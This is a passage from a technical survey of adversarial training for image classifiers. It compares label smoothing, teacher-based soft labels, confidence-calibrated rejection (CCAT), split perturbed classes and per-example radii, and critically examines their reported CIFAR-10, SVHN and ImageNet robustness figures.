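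For outputs between 5% and 95% dog, the two labels still give gradients of opposite sign. With equal weights, the best output at the shared input is 50% dog and the lowest loss is ln 2, as with one-hot labels. Part of that loss would remain without the conflict, because a 95% target has a minimum loss of 0.199 even for an isolated example. The conflict therefore adds 0.495 instead of 0.693, and this amount reaches zero only at α = 1, when the labels contain no information.

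If the dog has a weight of 0.7 and the cat 0.3, smoothing moves the best output from 70% dog to 68%. The classifier still predicts dog, so if the cat's own image is among the shared inputs, it still gets that image wrong. This is true for any α below 1 and any number of classes, because uniform smoothing shrinks all differences between the average targets by the same factor, which preserves their order. Any benefit therefore has to come from smoothing's effect on how a network learns.

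Smoothing that varies between examples can change which class has the highest average target. If the dog's target falls to 60% and the cat keeps its one-hot label, the average target for "dog" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is lower than the average for "cat".

### Smoothing that depends on the example

Customized Adversarial Training gives each training example its own radius ε_i and makes the label softer as that radius grows. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, define the target as

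$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u_i,$$

where u_i is a random set of class probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution that favours no class. The random part averages out to an even spread, so the expected target is ordinary label smoothing with α = cε_i. In their experiments c is 10 and the largest radius is 8/255. An example at that radius has an average target of about 72% for its own class and 3% for each of the other nine, while one with a radius of 0.005 keeps 95.5%.

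They argue that an image perturbed to the boundary between two classes should have a target of 50% for each. This supports softer labels in general, but not making labels softer as the radius grows. Their method enlarges each radius until the attack is about to succeed, so an example with a small radius can also end up at the boundary, yet its label is still almost one-hot. The rule also gives the softest labels to the examples that are easiest to defend, whereas difficulty-proportional smoothing gives them to the hardest.

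In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, combining individual radii with softer labels raised robust accuracy substantially, but neither did so alone.

Bilateral Adversarial Training perturbs the label as well as the image. Wang and Zhang, in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, take a share ε_y from the labelled class c and divide it among the other n − 1 classes in the way that roughly maximises the loss:

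$$y'_k=\frac{\varepsilon_y}{n-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{\min}+\gamma}{\bar v-v_{\min}+\gamma},\qquad v_k=-\log p_k .$$

Here v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average v among the wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. If all wrong classes are equally likely, each gets the same share, which is label smoothing.

For example, a model might assign a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.665 for dog, 0.245 for cat and 0.090 for frog. With ε_y = 0.2, the new target is 0.8 for dog, 0.002 for cat and 0.198 for frog. Almost all of the removed probability goes to frog, the least likely class. If a perturbation had made the dog look like a cat, an accurate label would move probability to "cat", so these labels describe ambiguous images poorly.

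Wang and Zhang designed them instead to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the image or the label. They had noticed that adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients than normal ones, and reasoned that small gradients would tend to make gradient-based attacks fail.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for both methods. The score-difference attack maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. Cheng and colleagues used 20 steps for their own networks, and Wang and Zhang used 100.

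| Training | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as listed by Cheng and colleagues | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| Customized, cross-entropy loss | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| Customized, mixed loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |
| Adversarial training, as reproduced by Wang and Zhang | 88.0% | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Bilateral | 92.9% | 63.7% | 60.7% |

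These numbers may be wrong. Neither paper reports AutoAttack results, and both contain other reasons for doubt. The customized network's 73.38% would be remarkable if correct, because it nearly equals the 73.71% of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which is far larger and had 300 million extra images. But the customized network loses more than 11 points when the attack switches to a different loss, and its accuracy hardly falls as the test radius increases towards 0.07, more than twice the standard value. The best bilateral network was trained at a radius of only 4/255, and training at the full test radius gave lower robust accuracy.

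Both groups ran further checks. Wang and Zhang increased the number of steps to 1,000, which lowered accuracy only to 59.3%. Cheng and colleagues tested their network on images that fool a normal network, and it classified 88.66% of them correctly. These checks make it less likely that the attacks were too short, but a long search can still stall in the same place every time.

### False robustness

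The suspicion has a precedent. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, proposed that label smoothing could replace adversarial training altogether. Their starting point was a linear approximation. If the gap between the correct score z_y and a wrong score z_k changes at a constant rate, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that closes the gap is

$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_1}.$$

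Adversarial training shrinks the denominator of this fraction more than the numerator. Shafahi and colleagues tried to produce the same effect with less computation. They trained on images with random Gaussian noise and either smoothed the labels or penalized large scores, which they call logit squeezing. The noise was essential, since on MNIST, accuracy under attack was 0% when they smoothed the labels without it.

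On CIFAR-10, smoothing with α = 0.95 and noise gave 90.70% clean accuracy and 53.93% under a 20-step cross-entropy attack at 8/255. The adversarially trained comparison network reached 87.25% and 45.84%, respectively. Under a score-difference attack, adversarial training did better, with 46.90% accuracy compared with 40.68% for smoothing.

Their stronger tests weakened the claim further. The accuracy of a network with logit squeezing fell from 52.30% under a 20-step attack to 40.94% under a 1,000-step attack, which they acknowledge is less robust than adversarial training. In the appendix, a network with α = 0.9 has 33.89% accuracy under the 20-step attack but 2.04% under a single-step attack. Both attacks search the same ball, so unless the entry is a misprint, that network has almost no robustness and the 20-step attack missed errors that the single step found.

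Fu and colleagues tested smoothing with neither noise nor adversarial examples. They used α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture at 8/255:

| Attack | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD against one wrong class at a time | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Self-adjusting cross-entropy PGD from AutoAttack | 6.86% | 49.35% |
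| PGD from 20 deliberately varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| Images perturbed to fool a normal network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Choosing better starting points for the attack reveals an error by the smoothed network in nearly every ball, although under ordinary PGD this network looks much more robust than the adversarially trained one. The smoothed network also misclassified more than 90% of the perturbed images in the last row, which were computed on another network without using the smoothed network's gradients.

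Small scores make the gradients small, but this doesn't explain why the 20-step attack with the score-difference loss left 74.10% accuracy. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and dividing all scores by the same number doesn't change the sign of a score-difference gradient. Smoothing must therefore change the shape of the loss around each image so that the search gets stuck. Fu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they say they did not find out why smoothing has this effect.

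### Uniform smoothing in adversarial training

Label smoothing might still help when combined with adversarial training, even though it fails as a replacement. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using two attacks from AutoAttack and a third that targets each wrong class. Without smoothing, ten training runs averaged 50.80% robust accuracy, with a spread of 0.23 points. Five smoothing weights between 0.01 and 0.2 gave between 50.26% and 51.25%, with no consistent trend. Lee and colleagues found a similarly small change when they smoothed every label equally.

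Smoothing slightly lowered robust accuracy when another classifier supplied the labels. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and labelled them with a normally trained network. With smoothing, robust accuracy fell from 58.41% to between 57.65% and 58.10% for all five weights, although smoothing should in theory limit the damage from errors in such pseudo-labels. Clean accuracy stayed near 91%. The largest drop in robust accuracy is about three times the spread between runs and the smallest is barely larger than it, so the evidence that smoothing does harm is moderate.

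One possible reason is that uniform smoothing softens the labels of clear and ambiguous photographs by the same amount. The network that produced the pseudo-labels also computed a probability for every class, and those probabilities could have distinguished the clear photographs from the ambiguous ones.

### Labels from a teacher

Knowledge distillation uses those probabilities. A trained network, the teacher, supplies soft labels for a second network, the student. In adversarial distillation the teacher is usually robust itself, and the student learns from perturbed images. A common loss for the student is

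$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(x')\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where x′ is the perturbed image, CE is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks output the same probabilities. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the student, this is cross-entropy with a label that is part one-hot and part teacher. The relabelling method of Dong and colleagues has the same structure.

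A teacher that labels the perturbed image can reduce label conflicts in a way that uniform smoothing cannot, because its output depends only on the input. Where the perturbation balls of a dog photograph and a cat photograph overlap, the teacher gives the same probabilities whichever photograph the attack started from. If the target comes entirely from the teacher (λ = 1), the conflict disappears. With λ = 0.8 and a teacher output of 60% dog, the target probability of "dog" is 68% for the dog example and 48% for the cat example. Uniform smoothing with α = 0.8 gives 60% and 40%, which also differ by 20 points, but it pulls the labels toward an even split instead of the teacher's estimate. If the teacher labels only the unperturbed photographs, the two examples can still have conflicting targets.

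The teacher's estimate may be wrong. An adversarially trained teacher also learned from one-hot labels that conflict at the shared input, so its output there may reflect little more than how many dog and cat examples are nearby.

A network can also produce soft labels without a separate teacher. In temporal ensembling, each training example has a target t that follows the network's own predictions p over successive passes through the data:

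$$t\leftarrow m\,t+(1-m)\,p.$$

If m = 0.9, a target that starts at 100% for "dog" falls to about 74% after ten passes in which the network predicts "dog" with 60% probability. Averaging keeps the target from following every fluctuation in the predictions. As in difficulty-proportional smoothing, the label softens most for images on which the network's confidence in the right class stays low, but averaging can also spread probability to the particular classes that the network confuses with the right one.

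### Why robust teachers can fail

A more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. Among the publicly available models that Lee and Chung tested in 2026, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was negatively correlated with the student's. The same network can also be a good or a bad teacher depending on when its training stops. When they took the teacher from the point of highest robust test accuracy, it reduced robust overfitting in a student of the same kind, but a teacher from the end of training, after it had overfitted, made the student's overfitting worse.

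Their explanation builds on the unlearnable examples described earlier, which the student can fit only by memorising noise. A more capable teacher is worse for this student because it detects a class signal in these examples that the student cannot represent, and so labels them with near certainty. These soft labels are almost one-hot, so the student overfits just as it would in ordinary adversarial training. A teacher that can't detect the signal either gives the examples the 50% labels that prevent the overfitting.

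Lee and Chung tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing two robust teachers using five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. The table shows averages over the five methods.

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
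|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's fall in robust accuracy from its peak, in points | 7.23 | 0.53 |

An entropy of 0.059 corresponds to a probability of roughly 99% on one class. The confident teacher's students scored close to the 41.42% that Dong and colleagues measured with one-hot labels in a separate experiment, as the theory predicts. The best of the ten students reached 52.73% under AutoAttack. The uncertain teacher produced better students than the confident one with every method, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of distillation loss.

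The two teachers are different networks with different training, so they differ in more than entropy. Lee and Chung also found a strong positive correlation between teacher entropy and student robustness across a larger group of teachers, which makes a coincidence less likely. A more direct test would be to soften one confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images and leave everything else unchanged.

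Clean accuracy was about 85% in both groups, some ten points lower than with normal training. Better soft labels prevented the late loss of robustness in these experiments but recovered little of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### Features that several classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer another explanation for why soft labels help. For example, wheels are good evidence against "frog", but they raise the scores of both "car" and "truck", and a one-hot "car" label penalises any probability on "truck". Wei and colleagues argue that networks learn such shared features early in adversarial training and drop them later to reduce the training loss further. A soft label that leaves some probability for "truck" removes part of the incentive to drop them.

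They illustrate this with three classes, such as dog, cat and frog. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to the shared ones.

For a dog, the feature shared with cats adds equally to the scores for "dog" and "cat", so it helps only against "frog". The feature shared with frogs likewise helps only against "cat". The dog's lead over either class is w₁ times its own feature plus w₂ times one shared feature, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can reduce that lead by 2ε(w₁ + w₂). The training loss in this model is the negative of the smaller lead, so it depends on the weaker of two shared features, whose average is μ − σ/√π. The average loss is therefore

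$$-w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)-w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}-2\varepsilon\Big),$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights finite.

Training uses the shared features only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2, but it uses each class's own features up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are about 0.36 and 0.5. At a radius of 0.4, training sets w₂ to zero, even though Wei and colleagues prove that a positive w₂ would give higher robust accuracy. They also prove that label smoothing raises the first limit, so the classifier keeps the shared features at larger radii.

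For real networks, they measure how much each feature contributes to each class's score and compare these contributions between classes. The sum of the positive similarities is higher when classes rely on the same features. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the sum was 25.6 when robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8%, and 9.0 at the end of training, when robust accuracy had fallen to 42.5%. The sum differed little between these two checkpoints when training used a teacher's soft labels, or when the radius was 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild.

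However, the similarity measure is a weak guide to robustness in general. After ten passes through the data, it was 16.7 and robust accuracy was only 36.9%, while the final network had about half that similarity and was more robust. Fitting one-hot labels very closely may also push the classes' features apart, so the lower similarity could be a result of overfitting rather than its cause. The theory does explain why uniform smoothing could help even when no balls overlap and every label is correct. But the nearly unchanged AutoAttack results of Gowal and colleagues suggest that the effect is small unless the soft labels give some wrong classes more probability than others.

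### Differences between classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes, and adversarial training tends to increase them. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, tried to reduce these differences by changing the labels. They add entries to the label that record how the image was altered, rather than spreading probability over the existing classes. A perturbed image of a dog has a target of 97% for "dog" and 3% for the perturbation entry.

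The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. It also gives the standard deviation of the error across classes, in percentage points.

| Training | Clean error | Deviation across classes, clean | Error under 40-step PGD | Deviation across classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.87% | 15.65 | 94.06% | 4.71 |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 17.78 | 70.32% | 15.77 |
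| Adversarial with extended labels | 26.70% | 16.76 | 32.70% | 15.33 |

The extended labels recover almost half of the lost clean accuracy and reverse about half of the increase in the clean deviation. The deviation is only 1.02 points, or 5.7%, lower than the adversarially trained network's, so most of the inequality between classes remains. Much of that inequality was already present with normal training.

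The robust results, unlike the clean ones, depend on the quality of the attack, and they are hard to believe. An error of 32.70% means 67.30% robust accuracy, while the much larger Swin-L network tested by Reznik and colleagues reached 62.3% under AutoAttack at about half the radius. The normally trained network also kept almost 6% accuracy under an attack that should have reduced it to nearly zero, which suggests that the PGD attack was weak. The extra entries may have weakened it further, because an attack that maximises cross-entropy can raise the loss by moving probability from "dog" to the perturbation entry without making any other animal more likely.

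## Confidence targets that fall with distance

Uniform label smoothing lowers the target confidence by the same amount whether an image's pixels have changed by one colour step or by eight. Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training (CCAT; Stutz et al., 2020) makes the target depend on the size of the perturbation. It trains the classifier to be confident at the original image and to assign equal probability to every class at the edge of the ball. The classifier can then reject inputs on which its confidence is low.

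### Training and rejection

Half of each CCAT batch consists of unperturbed images with one-hot labels. For every image x in the other half, with label y, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{k\neq y}\ p_k(x+\delta).$$

Ordinary PGD minimises the probability of the correct class, so it may stop at an input that CCAT would reject for low confidence and fail to find one that CCAT would misclassify with high confidence.

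The size of the perturbation then determines the weight of the original label:

$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho},\qquad \text{target}=\lambda\cdot\text{one-hot}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac1K .$$

Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, which makes the target fall very quickly. Suppose there are ten classes, the radius is 8 steps, and the image shows a dog. If the largest change in any colour value is one step, the target for "dog" is 34%, compared with 89% for ρ = 1. If the largest change is two steps, the distance is a quarter of the radius, so λ = 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056. The target is then about 15.1% for "dog" and 9.4% for each other class.

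The network learns little about which class is correct from perturbed images with such targets, so it has to learn that mostly from the clean half of the batch.

At test time, the classifier rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold τ. Stutz and colleagues set τ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the correctly classified clean images in a validation set. On SVHN, τ is about 0.6. The training target drops below τ at less than 6% of the radius, which is under half a colour step.

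### When the conflict disappears

In the earlier two-class example, a dog at 0 and a cat at 1.5 have balls of radius 1 that share the inputs from 0.5 to 1. Every shared input is at least half a radius from both examples, so with CCAT, λ is at most 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and both targets give each class almost exactly 50%. The conflict practically disappears, and the classifier can reject these inputs without rejecting either original example.

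Containment is harder, because a clean example then lies among the shared inputs. In the two-point problem, dogs at 0 make up a share p₀ of the data and cats at ε make up the rest. Suppose the classifier gets both right, so the attack moves each example to the other position. At position 0, the clean dogs contribute a weight of p₀ to "dog". The cats that the attack has moved there have a weight of 1 − p₀, which their softened target splits between the classes. With λ short for λ(ε), the totals are

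$$\text{dog: } p_0+\tfrac{1-\lambda}{2}(1-p_0),\qquad \text{cat: } \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}(1-p_0).$$

"Dog" has the larger total at position 0 if λ < p₀/(1 − p₀). At position ε, the condition for "cat" is λ < (1 − p₀)/p₀. For p₀ = 0.3, the two limits are 0.43 and 2.33, so λ(ε) must be below 0.43 for both labels to win at their own positions. At λ = 0.5, "dog" would get only 47.5% at position 0. CCAT's formula gives λ(ε) = 0, so the best outputs are 65% dog at position 0 and 85% cat at position ε. Both clean predictions are correct, whereas ordinary adversarial training misclassifies every dog.

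The condition fails when one class is rare, although Stutz and colleagues present it as sufficient for every p₀. Their proof overlooks a jump in the loss when the classifier's output is the same everywhere. In that case the attack gains nothing by moving an image, so the image stays in place and keeps its one-hot label. With p₀ = 0.1 and λ(ε) = 0, a classifier that outputs 90% cat everywhere has a total loss of 0.65 over the two halves of the batch, compared with 0.89 for the best classifier that gets both positions right. The correct classifier has the lower loss only if p₀ is between about 0.2 and 0.8.

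The paper also states that CCAT preserves robustness in this problem, which can't be true. A dog that an attacker moves to ε is identical to a clean cat, and the classifier labels it "cat" with 85% confidence. Any threshold that rejects the moved dog also rejects every clean cat.

### What a rejected input costs

Stutz and colleagues report a thresholded robust error instead of robust accuracy. An image counts as a failure only if the classifier gives some version of it, perturbed or not, a wrong label with confidence of at least τ. The number of failures is then divided by the number of images with at least one version that reaches this threshold. A classifier that recognised the exact original photographs and rejected everything else would therefore have an error of zero, although it would never answer correctly under attack.

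The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on batches that are half clean examples. Models trained with either method can reject inputs, but the clean errors are measured without rejection. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Clean error, normal | Clean error, adversarial | Clean error, CCAT | Thresholded robust error, adversarial | Thresholded robust error, CCAT |
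|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| SVHN | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT recovers 6.5 of the 8.3 points of clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. The balls around the stored training images don't overlap at this radius, so the gain can't come from resolving label conflicts between those images. It more likely comes from no longer requiring the network to classify perturbed images correctly.

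When the networks must answer every input, as the usual definition of robust accuracy requires, CCAT's error under attack is 95.0% on CIFAR-10, against 61.3% for adversarial training. On SVHN the figures are 91.0% and 56.9%.

Rejection helps against attacks not used in training. With an ℓ2 radius of 2, the thresholded robust error on CIFAR-10 is 52.2% for CCAT and 98.4% for adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues attribute CCAT's lower error to low confidence that extends beyond the training ball. At twice the ℓ∞ training radius, however, both methods fail on more than 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

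### Stronger attacks and tiny perturbations

CCAT's result on SVHN depended heavily on the attack. Its thresholded error was 22.8% under an attack with 1,000 steps that started at the original image, but only 5.2% under one with 2,000 steps and a random start. For adversarial training, the same two attacks gave 49.9% and 51.8%. Stutz and colleagues reached 39.1% on CCAT by combining seven kinds of attack with 84 restarts. They interpret the difficulty of finding errors as a sign that CCAT is harder to break, but it could equally mean that the searches get stuck and miss them.

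Later tests support the second reading. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT against a stronger set of attacks at 8/255. They counted an error if the classifier misclassified or rejected the clean image, or accepted and misclassified a perturbed one. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error was 72.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold. CCAT's advantage on SVHN also disappeared, with an error of 54.7% compared with 53.9% for the thresholded method.

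CCAT may be weakened by using different quantities for training and rejection. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart (2021)* points out that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class during training, but rejects test inputs based on the highest probability of any class. Training toward a uniform target does lower the probability of every wrong class, but only at the perturbations that the training attack finds.

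CCAT also rejects images that have hardly changed. When Chen and colleagues counted the rejection of perturbations up to 5% of the radius as an error, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 rose to 100%, while that of the adversarially trained network with a threshold rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%. At a radius of 8/255, 5% is a change of at most 0.4 colour steps, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The steep fall of the target explains much of CCAT's behaviour.

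Their own method rejects an input if a short search within about 1.4 colour steps of it finds a different prediction. With a TRADES network, its error on CIFAR-10 was 42.9% whether or not rejections of very slightly perturbed images counted as errors. A classifier can therefore have a reject option without rejecting nearly every perturbed image.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) saw the same over-rejection on MNIST in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*. They perturbed images by up to 0.05 to fool a different network. CCAT classified 91.2% of these images correctly without rejection, but rejected them all with a confidence threshold of 0.3 or more. It also rejected every image with perturbations of up to 0.3, which was useful because it would otherwise have misclassified 89.6% of them. These attacks were not designed to cause confident mistakes, which may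 be why none got past the threshold.

### Separate classes for perturbed images

Another way to avoid giving a perturbed dog the same one-hot label as a clean dog is to give it its own class. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) splits each of the K classes into a clean and a perturbed one, so CIFAR-10 has 20 classes, such as "clean dog" and "perturbed dog". For each training image of a dog, the method picks a random class other than these two, uses PGD to push the image towards it, and labels the result "perturbed dog". The network trains on both the original and the perturbed image.

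At test time, the user needs only the animal, so the method merges each pair by taking the larger probability:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k\le K}\ \max\big(p_k,\;p_{K+k}\big).$$

Suppose the network outputs 30% clean dog, 25% perturbed dog, 35% clean cat and 10% perturbed cat. The merged prediction is "cat" because 35% is the largest single value, even though the two dog classes add up to 55%. Adding each label's clean and perturbed probabilities instead made little difference on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy stayed at 95.01%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 40.08% to 39.81%.

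The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with an attacker who knows the merging rule.

| Dataset | Clean, normal | Clean, adversarial | Clean, split classes | Robust, adversarial | Robust, split classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43% | 85.10% | 95.01% | 51.52% | 40.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.30% | 56.73% | 75.18% | 24.12% | 18.17% |
| SVHN | 96.85% | 89.90% | 96.86% | 45.25% | 40.49% |

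Unlike CCAT, this method gives a prediction for every input. It recovers almost all the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but loses 11.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on SVHN. Giving the perturbed images eight times the weight of the clean ones changes the CIFAR-10 results to 92.56% clean and 45.91% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is then still 7.5 points higher than with adversarial training, and robust accuracy is 5.6 points lower.

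Levi and Kontorovich argue that two simple classes can be easier to learn than one complicated class. Their bound on the gap between training and test error grows with √(V + log(K/δ)), where V measures the complexity of each class boundary, K is the number of classes and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose V = 1,000, K = 10 and δ = 0.05. If splitting each class into two simpler ones cuts V in half, the bound falls by 29%, even though the number of classes doubles. The argument assumes that the attacker chooses a perturbation rule before seeing the data, which real attackers need not do. It doesn't require any balls to overlap, so it suits CIFAR-10.

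### Where the conflict goes

When two balls overlap but neither contains the other, the split moves the conflict to the perturbed labels. The clean dog at 0 and the clean cat at 1.5 lie outside the shared region, so neither position receives the other class's label. Between 0.5 and 1, an image can be labelled either "perturbed dog" or "perturbed cat", so the minimum loss on the perturbed images is still above zero.

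With containment, the conflict can still cause errors on clean examples. In the two-point problem, suppose the attack moves every example to the other position. At position 0, "clean dog" has weight p₀ and "perturbed cat" has weight 1 − p₀. If p₀ = 0.3, the network predicts "perturbed cat" there, and merging turns this into "cat". At position ε, it predicts "clean cat", which has weight 0.7. The classifier therefore gets every dog wrong, as with ordinary half-clean training. CCAT avoids this error because it trains the moved cats with a target of 50% for each class.

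After the separate labels are merged, the classifier still gives one answer per input, so the minimum error from the conflict graph also applies to it. Separate labels can lead training to a different solution, but that solution can't assign a shared input to both animals.

### Attacks that account for the extra classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, also add a second class for each original one. They argue that labels with all the probability on one class would make the network overfit to the training attack. Their method, DUCAT, therefore divides each label between the two classes, with most of the probability on the original class for clean images and on the extra class for perturbed ones.

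Wang and colleagues were motivated by the finding that up to 40% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images fool networks trained with four different methods. They conclude that perturbed images should not have to have the same class as the originals. However, the same pattern would appear if some images were hard for every network.

DUCAT proved less robust than reported under an attack that accounts for its extra classes. A standard attack tries to lower the score for "dog", which can push the image into the extra dog class, and merging then turns the prediction back into "dog". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lowers both dog scores together and gives more weight to the higher one. For DUCAT combined with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA, and clean accuracy was 88.81%. With MART,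 another form of adversarial training, robust accuracy fell less, from 50.18% to 39.83%.

Yu and colleagues tested only DUCAT networks. Levi and Kontorovich had already included the merging step in their main AutoAttack evaluation, and including it lowered their CIFAR-10 result from 50.31% to 40.08%. They also replaced the maximum with a smoother function, in case the maximum was obstructing the attack, but the results changed by only about 0.2 points. Their 40.08% is therefore more credible than DUCAT's original figure, though a stronger attack could still lower it.

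## Per-example radii and margin-based losses

Soft labels and extra classes leave the perturbation balls as they are. Other methods change the balls, usually by giving each training example its own radius. If examples i and j belong to different classes, their balls share no input as long as

$$\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j<\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

For a dog image at 0 and a cat image at 1.5, a uniform radius of 1 creates a conflict. Radii of 0.7 and 0.7 do not, and neither do radii of 1 and 0.4. Choosing the radii is hard because nobody knows where one class of photographs ends and another begins. Most methods use the partly trained network to attack each image, and keep the image's radius small if the attack succeeds.

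### Radii that follow the attack

Balaji and colleagues developed Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT) from their argument that CIFAR-10 balls overlap at 8/255. IAAT stores a radius ε for every training image and updates it on each pass through the data. With γ = 1.9 colour steps, the update picks a candidate as follows:

1. If PGD cannot change the prediction within ε + γ, the candidate is ε + γ.
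2. If PGD succeeds there but fails within ε, the candidate is ε.
3. If PGD succeeds within ε as well, the candidate is ε − γ.

The new radius is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the candidate, so it moves by at most 0.19 steps per pass. An image that starts at 8 steps and always fails would reach a radius of zero after about 42 passes. The network then trains on a version of the image perturbed within the new radius, with the original one-hot label. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, it trains on that image instead.

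An untrained network's predictions are close to random, so nearly every attack succeeds and the radii would shrink toward zero. IAAT therefore starts with a warm-up at a fixed radius of 8 steps. The warm-up lasts five epochs for a ResNet-18 and ten for a WideResNet. The average radius later settles at about 11 steps, above the usual 8, though some images end up well below 8.

The table compares IAAT with adversarial training at a fixed radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is for a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255.

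| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

A second table in the paper gives the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's clean accuracy as 90.67%, with identical robust results, so its gain in clean accuracy is either 4.5 or 3.8 points.

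A smaller fixed radius also raises clean accuracy, so IAAT needs to be compared with more than training at 8/255. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every whole-number radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these networks. The warm-up shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Without it, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reached 89.62% clean accuracy but only 38.08% robust accuracy.

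On ImageNet, they compared IAAT with a fixed training radius of 16/255 and kept every individual radius at 4 steps or more. The results for a ResNet-50 depend on the strength of the attack:

| Attack radius | Fixed radius | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

IAAT gains 11.7 points of accuracy on clean images and loses 13.1 points under attack at the full radius. A fixed radius of 8 or 10 steps might have produced a similar trade-off, but the ImageNet experiments do not include such a radius. The attacker had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so these figures are not comparable with RobustBench figures.

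All of these tests predate AutoAttack. The PGD attack was long enough that it probably did not stop too early, but PGD can still miss errors because of the loss it maximises.

Customized Adversarial Training, which makes labels softer as the radius grows, has a simpler rule for setting the radius. Cheng and colleagues start every image at a radius of zero and attack it at slightly more than its current radius. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger radius, up to a maximum of 8/255; otherwise its radius stays the same. The same attack supplies the perturbed training image, so the rule adds almost no computation, whereas IAAT needs one or two extra attacks per image.

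An example with two linearly separable classes, each 1.75 from the ideal boundary, motivates the use of individual radii. Adversarial training produces a good boundary at a radius of 1 but a badly distorted one at a radius of 4, where many balls cross the ideal boundary.

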